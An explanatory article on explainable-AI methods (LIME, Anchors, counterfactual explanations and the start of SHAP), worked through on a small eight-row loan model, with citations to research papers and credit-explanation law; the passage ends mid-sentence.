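# Explaining black-box classifiers: LIME, SHAP and explanations from training data

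## What it means to explain a black-box classifier

A classifier is a computer program that takes a description of a case, such as a loan application or a patient's record, and returns a category or a score for how likely each category is. The pieces of information in the description are called features. Most classifiers today learn from examples. Developers collect past cases whose correct category, called the label, they already know, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs fit those labels.

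The most accurate classifiers often contain millions of learned numbers, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing about why one applicant gets a loan and another does not. Explainable AI is the field that tries to supply those reasons. Two of its best-known methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs near one input, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features using a rule from game theory. Both change the input and observe how the output changes. Other methods trace a prediction back to the examples the classifier learned from.

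### A lender's model in eight rows

A very small classifier is enough to show how all of these work. Suppose a lender asks applicants three yes/no questions: whether they have a steady job (J), savings (S) and a long credit history (H). The lender holds records on 80 past applicants, ten for each of the eight possible sets of answers, and knows who repaid. For a new applicant, the model looks up the ten past applicants who gave the same answers and returns the share who repaid. The lender approves the applicant if that share is 0.5 or above.

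| Features present | Past applicants who repaid | Model's output | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | refuse |
| J | 4 of 10 | 0.4 | refuse |
| S | 3 of 10 | 0.3 | refuse |
| H | 2 of 10 | 0.2 | refuse |
| J, S | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | approve |
| J, H | 4 of 10 | 0.4 | refuse |
| S, H | 3 of 10 | 0.3 | refuse |
| J, S, H | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | approve |

The model returns 0.8 for an applicant with a steady job, savings and a long credit history, and the lender approves. Anyone can check a proposed explanation of the 0.8 against the whole model, because it fits in a table. But with thirty yes/no features, the table would need more than a billion rows.

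### Querying a model without opening it

Someone who can submit inputs to a model and read the outputs, and can do nothing else, has what Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call black-box access. A black box, in the sense that matters for LIME and SHAP, is a model that people query without using its internal workings. The lender's own engineers could open theirs and may still prefer to treat it as a black box. (Usage varies: *ReasonX* (2026) applies the term to any model too complex to interpret, whoever holds it.)

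A query may return the score or only the verdict. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) let the function being explained return either the probability of a class or a yes or no. An applicant with a steady job but neither of the other two features scores 0.4, and an applicant with none of the three scores 0.2, but an interface that shows only verdicts would return the same refusal for both.

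Queries are easy to repeat, and the same procedure works on any model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) contrasts this with an audit of a firm's human hiring practices, where an investigator can't rerun the same candidate with one detail changed. Eight queries cover every possible input to the lender's model, but no practical number can do so for a large model. Casper and colleagues point out that evaluators therefore have to choose inputs by rule of thumb, and that their choices can bias their conclusions.

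LIME and SHAP are post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training without changing it. The alternative is a model that a person can follow directly, such as a short scorecard. In their general form, LIME and SHAP are also model-agnostic. They work on any model because they need only its inputs and outputs, whereas a model-specific method uses the internals of one type of model and does not work on others. LIME and SHAP are also local, meaning that they explain one prediction at a time. Global methods describe a model's behaviour over all its inputs. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) lists partial dependence plots, which show how the average output changes with one feature, among the common global methods. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) stresses that these distinctions are independent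 of each other. Most methods in that field are post-hoc and local, but specific to one kind of model.

Ribeiro and colleagues warn against reading a local explanation as a global one, because a feature can matter a lot overall but hardly at all in a particular case. For example, a model might rely heavily on house values across its customers but not use them for someone who rents.

### Who wants an explanation, and for what

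In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) set out three aims for explanations addressed to the person affected: understanding the decision, finding grounds to contest it, and learning what to change for a better result next time. They argued that none of these requires explaining the model's internal logic. Their example is an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000, which someone can establish by querying the model.

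In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, contained no binding right to an explanation, but in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people subject to an automated credit assessment are entitled to one. In that case, an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, relying on an assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court required a description from which the customer could understand which personal data went into the decision and how, and said that providing the algorithm alone would not be enough. It added that it could be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

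American lenders must give the principal reasons for a refusal. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of that rule by the US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It adds that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" without adding "too short". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a 2026 revision of the regulation kept the duty to give reasons.

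Developers, by contrast, use explanations to find defects. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a data set in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the outcome to be predicted. A classifier trained on such data can do very well on held-back test cases by using the ID, and then fail on new patients. The problem would not show up in the accuracy figure, but it would be obvious from an explanation that listed "patient ID" near the top.

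Someone who has to act on a prediction may also want an explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. They imagine a doctor whose software predicts flu and lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can use medical knowledge to judge whether those are sensible grounds. In the loan example, deciding whether to trust the prediction is the most likely reason to ask for an explanation, since an approved applicant has nothing to contest but a loan officer may still wonder whether to rely on the 0.8.

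### Two different questions

"Why 0.8?" can be a question about the application or about the training data. *MAGIC* (2025) divides machine learning into three steps: choosing training data, running a learning algorithm on it, and evaluating the resulting model. We can keep the trained model fixed and ask what the score would have been without the savings. We can also go back to the first step and ask what the same application would have scored if one of the 80 past applicants had never been in the records.

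A feature attribution scores each feature of the input by how much it contributed to one prediction, while a training-data explanation points to the training examples that influenced the prediction. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have pursued the two largely in isolation while using much the same techniques. For example, one can blank out a feature to see how the output changes. Leave-one-out retraining similarly removes a training example, retrains the model and compares the predictions.

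Neither answer can replace the other. An attribution can show that the applicant's savings influenced the decision, but not whether the lender's records on savers are reliable. A list of influential past applicants is relevant to the reliability of those records, but a refused applicant can use it only to dispute them.

The question about features also has to be made more precise before anyone can compute an answer. "Without the savings" might mean that the applicant answered no, or that the answer is unknown and the model uses a typical value instead. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, survey the methods that answer this question and conclude that each depends on a choice about what to compare the input with or what counts as a missing feature. So two methods can disagree about the same prediction even if neither contains a mistake.

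### What each question requires

An output of 0.8 could mean that eight of ten past applicants repaid, or 800 of 1,000. In the second case, any single applicant would matter far less. Outputs alone therefore cannot show how much a training example matters, even for a model this simple.

The usual labels for levels of access are ambiguous about training data. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) includes it in "white-box" access, while Casper and colleagues use "white-box" for access to the model's internals and put training data under a separate heading, "outside-the-box" access. Listing what a person has access to is clearer than using these labels.

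| What the person holds | What it allows | Which question it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Querying the model on inputs of one's choice | Features, by LIME, SHAP and similar methods |
| Model internals | Reading the weights and computing how the output responds to small changes in them | Features, by model-specific methods; training examples, if the training data are also available |
| Training data | Inspecting past cases and their labels | Training examples, but only in combination with the model or the means to retrain it |
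| Ability to retrain | Training again on altered data | Training examples, by direct comparison, given the training data |

In addition to what the first row shows, SHAP needs a set of example cases, called background data, to fill in the features it treats as unknown. Influence functions belong in the second row. They estimate, without retraining, what removing a training example would do.

Having less access changes what we can ask about a training example. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, observe that someone who can rerun the training can ask how much an example contributed to the model, but someone with only the finished model and the training data can at most ask how sensitive the model is to the example now. They propose measuring this sensitivity by training the finished model a little further,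 with and without the example.

Someone who has the training data but not the model might train a stand-in and study that instead. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*. Stand-ins from the same model family as the target model approximated its attribution scores well, even when they differed from it in size, but those from another family did not, even when trained to imitate the target's outputs.

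Loan applicants usually have less access to the model than any row of the table describes. The same paper gives financial risk engines as an example of systems that outsiders cannot query at all, and an applicant typically sees only the decision on their own application. So when LIME or SHAP is used to explain a credit decision, the lender or someone the lender has given access normally runs the method, and the applicant cannot check the explanation they receive.

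### Faithful, stable, useful

An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents what the model does for the input in question. If a classifier relies on patient IDs, a faithful explanation will include them, even though that makes no medical sense. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They worry that a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation could mistake that explanation for the model's real reasoning.

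Jacovi and Goldberg refer to the model's "reasoning process", while Shanklin and colleagues refer to its behaviour. A method that has access only to outputs can at most explain the model's behaviour, because querying cannot distinguish two models that return the same output for every input, even if they work differently inside.

Even as a matter of behaviour, faithfulness has no single measure. Shanklin and colleagues compare several and prove that they can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these are sufficiency, which keeps only the features an explanation names and checks that the score holds up, and comprehensiveness, which deletes those features and checks that the score falls. Suppose a model refuses anyone with a bankruptcy or a missed payment, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the bankruptcy passes the sufficiency test, because the bankruptcy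 alone leads to refusal. It fails the comprehensiveness test, because the model still refuses the applicant for the missed payment when the bankruptcy is deleted. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone says what the explanation claims, and that its intended use has to settle this. One way to complete the requirement is LIME's local fidelity, which measures how closely the simple explanation matches the model's outputs near the explained input.

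It helps to test an explanation method on a model whose workings are known. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared a transparent model's true ranking of features with the rankings from SHAP and LIME, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. SHAP's agreement rose from 0.72 to 0.87 as it drew more samples, while LIME's levelled off at about 0.63.

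Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone reruns the procedure or changes the input slightly. Reruns can differ because some methods choose their queries at random. *RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Interactive Explainability in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) attributes LIME's instability to this randomness. If two runs on the same model and the same applicant name different main reasons, at least one is a poor guide to that model. But stability doesn't show that an explanation is a good guide, since a procedure that answered "savings" for every applicant would be perfectly stable and explain nothing.

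How useful an explanation is depends on what people can do with it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish tests in which people carry out the real task, simpler experiments with people, and formal measures that involve no people. Formal measures are much easier to obtain, but they don't show whether an explanation would help a loan officer make better decisions.

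An explanation can help people without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the explanations that highlight words and would make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its output. The European judges had in mind the opposite failure, where an explanation is faithful but doesn't help. If a lender sent a refused customer its complete algorithm, the explanation would be perfectly faithful, but the customer still wouldn't know what to dispute.

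## How LIME, Anchors and counterfactuals probe around one input

LIME, Anchors and counterfactual explanations all test the model on altered versions of a single input. LIME gives each feature a number, Anchors produces an if-then rule, and a counterfactual explanation is a nearby input with a different outcome. For example, the lender's model scores the applicant with a steady job, savings and a long credit history at 0.8. LIME gives the job a somewhat larger number than the savings, and gives the credit history zero. Anchors produces the rule that anyone with a job and savings gets the loan. A counterfactual explanation is that the lender would have refused the same applicant without the savings.

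### How LIME works

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the original model's behavior near the input. This can work because a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near any one input. Ribeiro and colleagues leave the type of simple model open and mention decision trees as an option, but they and the public software use weighted sums.

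LIME first rewrites the input as a list of yes/no entries that a person can understand. For a text, each entry records whether a certain word is present, even if the classifier represents words as long lists of numbers. The input being explained has a 1 for every entry, because 1 means "as in the original". For the approved applicant, the three entries are the job, the savings and the credit history. For an applicant without savings, the second entry would be "has no savings", and changing it to 0 would give the applicant savings.

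LIME then switches randomly chosen entries to 0, turns each altered list back into something the model can read (a text with some words missing, for instance) and records the model's output. Altered inputs close to the original get a large weight and distant ones a small weight. Finally, LIME looks for the weighted sum that best reproduces the recorded outputs, with errors on the heavily weighted ones costing most. In symbols, the explanation of input $x$ is

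$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $g$ is a candidate from the class $G$ of simple models, $z$ is an altered input and $z'$ is its yes/no list. The weighting function $\pi_x$, called the kernel, shrinks as the distance $D$ from the original grows, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets how fast it shrinks.

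The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for sums with up to $K$ features and to infinity for longer ones, so an explanation can use at most $K$ features. Finding the best $K$ features would take too long, so they choose them with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, and then refit the chosen features by least squares. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, note that the public software uses ridge regression for the final fit, which adds a mild penalty on large coefficients.

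This probing requires thousands of queries. On a laptop in 2016, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds with 5,000 altered inputs, while explaining one prediction of a large image classifier took about ten minutes.

### LIME on the loan model

With three yes/no features there are only eight possible inputs, so we can skip the sampling and fit the sum to all of them. If we weight all eight equally, each coefficient is the average output of the four rows with the feature minus the average of the four rows without it. That is 0.6 minus 0.25, or 0.35, for the job and 0.55 minus 0.30, or 0.25, for the savings. The coefficient for credit history is 0. With a constant of 0.125, the sum predicts 0.725 for the applicant, while the model returns 0.8.

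The fit is imperfect because the lender's model is not a weighted sum. Written as a formula, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, it is

$$f = 0.2 + 0.2J + 0.1S + 0.3JS$$

The last term is a bonus of 0.3 for having both a job and savings. A weighted sum cannot represent a bonus that depends on two features together, so with equal weights the fit gives half of it to each feature.

A narrower kernel divides the bonus differently. The table uses the number of changed answers as the squared distance and omits the ridge penalty. The coefficient for credit history is 0 at every width.

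| Kernel width $\sigma$ | Weight of a row with one changed answer | Job | Savings | Sum's prediction for the applicant (model: 0.8) | Sum's prediction for someone with none of the three (model: 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited | 1 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.725 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.80 | −0.09 |
| approaching 0 | approaching 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.10 |

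At the narrow end, the sum matches the model exactly on six of the eight rows. On the other two, where the applicant has neither a job nor savings, it predicts a repayment share below zero. At the wide end, it is off by 0.075 on every row.

Both sets of coefficients are correct, but they measure different things. The 0.35 is the average difference a job makes across all eight kinds of applicant. The 0.5 is how much this applicant's score would fall without the job, from 0.8 to 0.3. The narrow coefficients add up to 0.9, so they can't be read as shares of the 0.8 score.

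The limit $K$ on the explanation's length can affect the explanation more than the kernel width does. With $K = 1$ and equal weights, LIME keeps only the job and leaves out the savings, even though losing the savings would be enough for a refusal.

### Tables, texts and images

The public LIME software has separate versions for text, tables of numbers and images. Mardaoui and Garreau describe the text version. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the version for tables, and *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the one for images.

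| | Tables | Texts | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| An entry is 1 if | the value lies in the same band as the original value | the word is present | the patch is visible |
| How LIME alters the input | picks a band at random for each feature and draws a value from it | picks how many words to delete, then which ones | hides each patch with probability one half |
| Distance | straight-line | cosine | cosine |

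For tabular data, the bands are normally quartiles, so LIME needs example data to compute them. The income coefficient then applies to having an income in the third quartile, for example, compared with having one outside it. When LIME deletes a word from a text, it removes every occurrence. For texts and images, the cosine distance depends only on the share of words or patches removed.

For images, LIME first divides the picture into patches of similar colour, called superpixels. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a network mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. LIME highlighted the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable.

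When LIME hides a patch of an image, it fills the patch with a replacement, by default the patch's own average colour. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that a patch can get a coefficient near zero merely because it resembles its replacement, even if the model relies on it. For example, filling a patch of plain blue sky with its average blue changes almost nothing.

Many further versions exist. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey, cites variants for graphs, time series and models that predict survival times.

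### How local is "local"?

The kernel width sets how large a neighbourhood the explanation covers, and the user either chooses it or accepts the default. With an unlimited width, the explanation is global, so every applicant in the loan model would get the same sum. With a very narrow kernel, explanations differ between applicants. For someone with none of the three features, a job would add only 0.2 and savings only 0.1, because neither brings the bonus by itself.

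Wachter and colleagues compare the choice of width to giving directions to a driver who wants to go north. For a short trip, pointing north is enough. For a longer one, the road that starts out northward may double back, and for a very long one the driver should ignore the compass and find the motorway. They also fit straight lines to a wavy curve around the same point over different ranges, and some of the lines slope up while others slope down.

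The same thing happens on real classifiers. When Mardaoui and Garreau varied the width for one document, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The default for text is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose a better value. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, found no explanation for the tabular default of 0.75 either. For a wine classifier, widths of 0.1, 0.75 and 100 gave them three different explanations for its classification of the same wine.

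At 0.1, all the coefficients were zero. In the software, a very narrow kernel puts nearly all the weight on the original input, and one point isn't enough to estimate any feature's effect. The altered inputs get so little weight that the ridge penalty outweighs them and shrinks the coefficients to zero. The loan table's calculation leaves out this penalty, so there the narrowest kernel gives the most exact description of what each loss would do to the applicant.

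Tan, Tian and Li (2023) calculated in *GLIME* that, for an image with 20 patches and a width of 0.25, hiding one patch reduces the weight to about one ten-millionth, and hiding half of them reduces it to about $10^{-70}$. These figures assume straight-line distance. With the cosine distance that Garreau and Mardaoui give as the default for images, an image with half its patches hidden has a weight of about 0.5 at the same width. Readers therefore need to know which distance was used to interpret a reported kernel width.

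Gaudel and colleagues propose drawing the altered inputs from the intended neighbourhood, instead of drawing them widely and then giving most of them little weight. Tan and colleagues propose a similar fix. Sampling this way makes narrow explanations possible, but they are not always useful. Gaudel and colleagues observe that a random forest's output is constant over small regions, so in a small enough neighbourhood no feature makes any difference.

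### What LIME promises

Given a kernel, a set of altered inputs and a cap on the explanation's length, LIME tries to find the simple model that best fits the classifier's outputs. Even the best fit may be poor. The user can check it by comparing the simple model's predictions with the classifier's outputs for the altered inputs, which LIME already has. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing the user the result along with the explanation.

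A common measure of fit is $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a fit no better than a constant. For the loan model with equal weights, it is 0.89. For two of the wines, Gaudel and colleagues found that it stayed below about 0.6 at every width they tried, so the explanation missed at least 40% of the variation in the classifier's output, which the coefficients alone do not show.

Ribeiro and colleagues conceded two limits from the start. First, the yes/no entries may be unable to express what the model does. In their example, no list of visible and hidden patches can explain a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", because the tone covers the whole image. Second, if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful weighted sum. The bonus in the loan model is a mild case of the second limit.

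### What the coefficients converge to

LIME's coefficients vary from run to run, but they converge as the number of samples grows. Garreau and von Luxburg calculated the values they converge to in the simplest case, a linear model applied to tabular data that follow a normal distribution.

Reassuringly, they proved that each coefficient is proportional to the model's own slope for that feature, and that features the model ignores get zero. But the ratio between coefficient and slope differs from feature to feature. They tested a model with ten features whose output was ten times the first feature minus ten times the second. Those two features matter equally, yet their coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. When they reduced the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the second coefficient vanished.

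The bands are responsible. For a model with slope $a_j$ on feature $j$, the formula amounts to

$$\beta_j = a_j\,\bigl(m_j^{\text{in}} - m_j^{\text{out}}\bigr)$$

where $m_j^{\text{in}}$ is the feature's weighted average among altered inputs inside the original's band, and $m_j^{\text{out}}$ is its average among those outside. Suppose an applicant has a middling income. The altered applicants outside the band are partly richer and partly poorer. If they happen to average out to the same income as those inside it, the coefficient is zero, however heavily the model relies on income. The kernel width affects both averages, so an unlucky width can make a feature disappear.

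Garreau and von Luxburg also showed that the fitted sum generally misses the model's output at the input it is meant to explain, even though the model is as simple as possible. Their analysis simplifies some parts of the software, such as how it measures distance, so the value 0.53 has no special meaning outside their setup. But Mardaoui and Garreau report that later work on a version very close to the default found features cancelling out in the same way.

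The results are more favourable for texts and images, where there are no bands. If the model is a weighted sum of word scores, LIME's coefficient for a word is approximately the model's weight for that word times the word's score in the document. The coefficients are also additive, so the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations.

Garreau and Mardaoui then studied a detector that responds only when a certain shape is fully visible. If the shape covers $p$ patches, each patch gets a coefficient of about $1/2^{p-1}$. With two patches, each gets one half, the same split that the equal-weight fit gave the loan bonus. With five, each gets only one sixteenth, although hiding any one of them would switch the detector off. A feature can therefore have a small coefficient even when it is necessary for the prediction.

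These results hold in the limit of many samples, and the proofs do not show that ordinary use comes near it. For images, the number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the seventh power of the number of patches and with $e^{4/\nu^2}$, where $\nu$ is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, the second factor alone is about $6 \times 10^{27}$, while the software draws 1,000 samples. Far fewer samples than the guarantee requires are probably enough, since 1,000 gave roughly the predicted coefficients in the paper's experiment on a handwritten digit.

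### Anchors

A LIME explanation doesn't specify which inputs it applies to. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) illustrates the problem with a classifier that labels sentences positive or negative. For "This movie is not bad", LIME gives the word "not" a positive coefficient. A reader who applies this to a sentence containing "not good" will guess wrong.

The alternative is an anchor, a rule made of conditions that the input meets and that are almost always enough to produce the model's prediction, whatever the other features are. For the sentence about the movie, the anchor is "not" and "bad" together. The rule doesn't apply if either word is missing.

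Two quantities describe a rule $A$. Both depend on a perturbation distribution $D$, which determines how the method generates altered inputs $z$:

$$\text{prec}(A) = P\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ meets } A\bigr), \qquad \text{cov}(A) = P\bigl(z \text{ meets } A\bigr)$$

A rule's precision is how often the classifier's prediction stays the same when the rule holds, and its coverage is how often the rule holds. A rule counts as an anchor if its precision reaches a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. Among anchors, they prefer the one with the largest coverage.

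For the approved applicant, with all eight rows of the loan model equally likely, some of the candidates are:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| steady job | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| savings | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| long credit history | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| steady job and savings | 1 | 0.25 |
| all three | 1 | 0.125 |

"Steady job and savings" is an anchor with a precision of 1. "Steady job" alone is not an anchor, because half of the applicants with a job lack savings and the lender refuses them. Adding the credit history to "steady job and savings" halves the coverage without raising the precision.

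With many features, there are too many possible rules to list. The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. Each round produces candidates whose precision is unknown, and the method has to find the best ones with as few queries as possible. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. The method keeps a range of plausible values for each candidate's precision and uses its next queries on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. It carries the ten best rules into the next round, so one bad early choice does not ruin the search. It also drops any rule with less coverage than the best anchor so far, because adding conditions cannot increase coverage. The search always ends, since a rule that lists every feature of the input has a precision of 1.

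The rule comes with a statistical guarantee that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$ ($\delta = 0.05$ in the paper), its true precision reaches the threshold. LIME has no comparable guarantee, but this one holds only for inputs drawn from $D$. Suppose that 97 of every 100 applicants with a steady job also have savings, and that $D$ reflects this. Then "steady job" has a precision of 0.97 and qualifies as an anchor, with more coverage than the longer rule, even though the model is the same as before. A loan officer who applied the shorter rule in a town where few people have savings would usually be wrong.

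$D$ is difficult to choose in practice. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the patches named in the rule and lay a different picture over the rest, which produces beagles under water and beagles with human bodies. They call these images unrealistic, and *GANchors* (2019) proposes generating more natural ones. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues replace words with similar ones, but Lopardo and colleagues report in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) that the official software uses a different distribution, so its guarantee applies to different inputs from those in the original paper. The software also looks for the shortest anchor instead of the one with the largest coverage, because short rules tend to cover more.

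Ribeiro and colleagues compared LIME and anchors on three tabular datasets, with three models each, using simulated users who applied each explanation to new cases. Where an anchor applied, it gave the right verdict between 93% and 99.7% of the time on average. LIME's sums were right 66% to 81% of the time, but the simulated users applied them to every case, however distant, although local explanations are meant only for nearby cases. When they restricted LIME to cases where it could match the precision of anchors, neither method clearly covered more cases. The anchors applied to between 1% and 29% of cases.

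Some anchors are short and informative. In a model of loans from the Lending Club website, a credit score of 649 or below was enough for the model to predict "bad loan". Anchors become unwieldy near a decision boundary. Another model gave a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine of his twelve features. The Anchors paper acknowledges that such a rule reveals little except that the case was close, and that LIME may be the better choice for such cases.

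### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant with a steady job but without savings or a long credit history scores 0.4, and the lender refuses. With savings, the applicant would have scored 0.8 and the lender would have approved. This is a complete counterfactual explanation in the sense of Wachter and colleagues. It gives different values for some features and the output the model would have returned with everything else unchanged. Ideally, the changes are as small as possible.

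To find one for an input $x$, Wachter and colleagues choose a target output $y'$ and solve

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term pulls the model's output for the new input $x'$ towards the target, and the second keeps $x'$ close to the original input. In practice, the method solves the problem repeatedly, increasing $\lambda$ each time, until the output is close enough to the target.

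Despite its title, "Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" uses the same optimisation procedure that trains neural networks. The procedure follows the model's gradients, so running the search requires more than query access. For a model with a few yes/no features, trying out the alternatives is enough.

Much depends on the distance $d$. Wachter and colleagues show this with a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their entrance exam score. They looked for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, the search preferred to alter the grade average, because its numbers are small, and proposed values such as 8.4 and −1.6, which no student could have. They recommend this distance instead:

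$$d(x, x') = \sum_{k} \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

$\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation, a measure of how much feature $k$ typically varies in the data. Dividing by it makes features with different units comparable. Adding up absolute differences instead of squares favours solutions that change few features, which are easier to communicate. With this distance, the grade averages did not change and the exam scores moved to plausible values.

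An input usually has several counterfactuals. The approved applicant has two equally near ones, since losing either the job or the savings would lead to a refusal. With numerical features, a refused applicant might get the loan with a higher income, a smaller debt, or a bit of both, and which is nearest depends on how distance is measured. The search can also stop at different solutions depending on where it starts. Wachter and colleagues make use of this and recommend giving people several counterfactuals, because the nearest may involve something they can't change.

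A nearby input with a different outcome is not always realistic. For images, the same kind of search produces adversarial perturbations, which are changes too small for a person to see that change the network's label for the image. The method also treats features as independent, so it may produce a counterfactual in which someone without a job has savings, although most people would need a job to save. Wachter and colleagues defend this simplification on the grounds that a causal model of such connections is very hard to build and that people can check their data for errors without one.

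A counterfactual shows only some of what a decision depends on. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for the black students changed their race as well as their exam score, which is evidence that the predictions depended on race. The same network's counterfactuals for the white students did not mention race. The refused loan applicant learns that savings would have been enough, but not that this is true only because of the job. Without the job, savings would have brought the score to only 0.3.

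## How SHAP divides a prediction among features

In LIME, the kernel width determines how much of the loan model's bonus for having both a job and savings goes to each feature. Instead of a kernel width, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory that divides a joint bonus equally among the features that produce it. To apply the rule, we have to decide what the model's output would be if we knew only some of the features. Game theory doesn't settle that choice, and much of the dispute about SHAP is over how to make it.

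### Sharing the gains of a joint effort

Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician, published the rule in 1953. Suppose several players can earn money together, and a value function $v$ gives the amount that any group of them would earn. To decide what each player deserves, let them join one at a time and credit each with the increase in earnings on joining. That increase depends on who is already there, so Shapley averaged it over all the orders in which the players could join. The average is the player's Shapley value:

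$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(M-|T|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $M$ players, and $T$ runs over the groups without player $i$. The bracketed term is the player's marginal contribution to $T$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $T$ join before $i$.

Only this rule meets four requirements, which game theorists call axioms:

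- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the whole group earns.
- Symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the players take part in two games, each player's share of the combined earnings is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

To explain a prediction, SHAP treats the features as players and the model's output as their earnings. The applicant has a steady job (J), savings (S) and a long credit history (H). Here, the value of a group of features is the model's output for someone who has those features and lacks the others. The three features can join a group in six orders.

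| Order of joining | Job adds | Savings add | Credit history adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| J, S, H | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| J, H, S | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| S, J, H | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| S, H, J | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| H, J, S | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| H, S, J | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 |

Each row divides the same 0.6, which is the applicant's score of 0.8 minus the score of 0.2 for someone with none of the three features. The whole bonus goes to either the job or the savings, whichever is added later. Each is added later in half of the orders, so each gets half of the bonus on average.

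LIME with equal weights also gave 0.35, 0.25 and 0. The two methods give the same values here because the loan model has no bonus that depends on more than two features. They give different values for the previous section's detector, which responds only when five image patches are all visible. LIME's coefficient for each patch was one sixteenth, but the Shapley value is one fifth because each patch is the last to join in one fifth of the orders.

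### From games to predictions

Statisticians had already used Shapley values to divide a regression's goodness of fit among its predictors. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trace their use for explaining single predictions to a 2009 paper by Erik Štrumbelj, Igor Kononenko and a co-author. The three researchers trained a separate model on every possible subset of the features to find out what the model would predict without the rest. In 2014 Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead kept one model and averaged its output over other values of the missing features. They also estimated the Shapley values by sampling instead of computing them exactly.

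Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, then pointed out that this method, LIME and four others all produce explanations of the same form:

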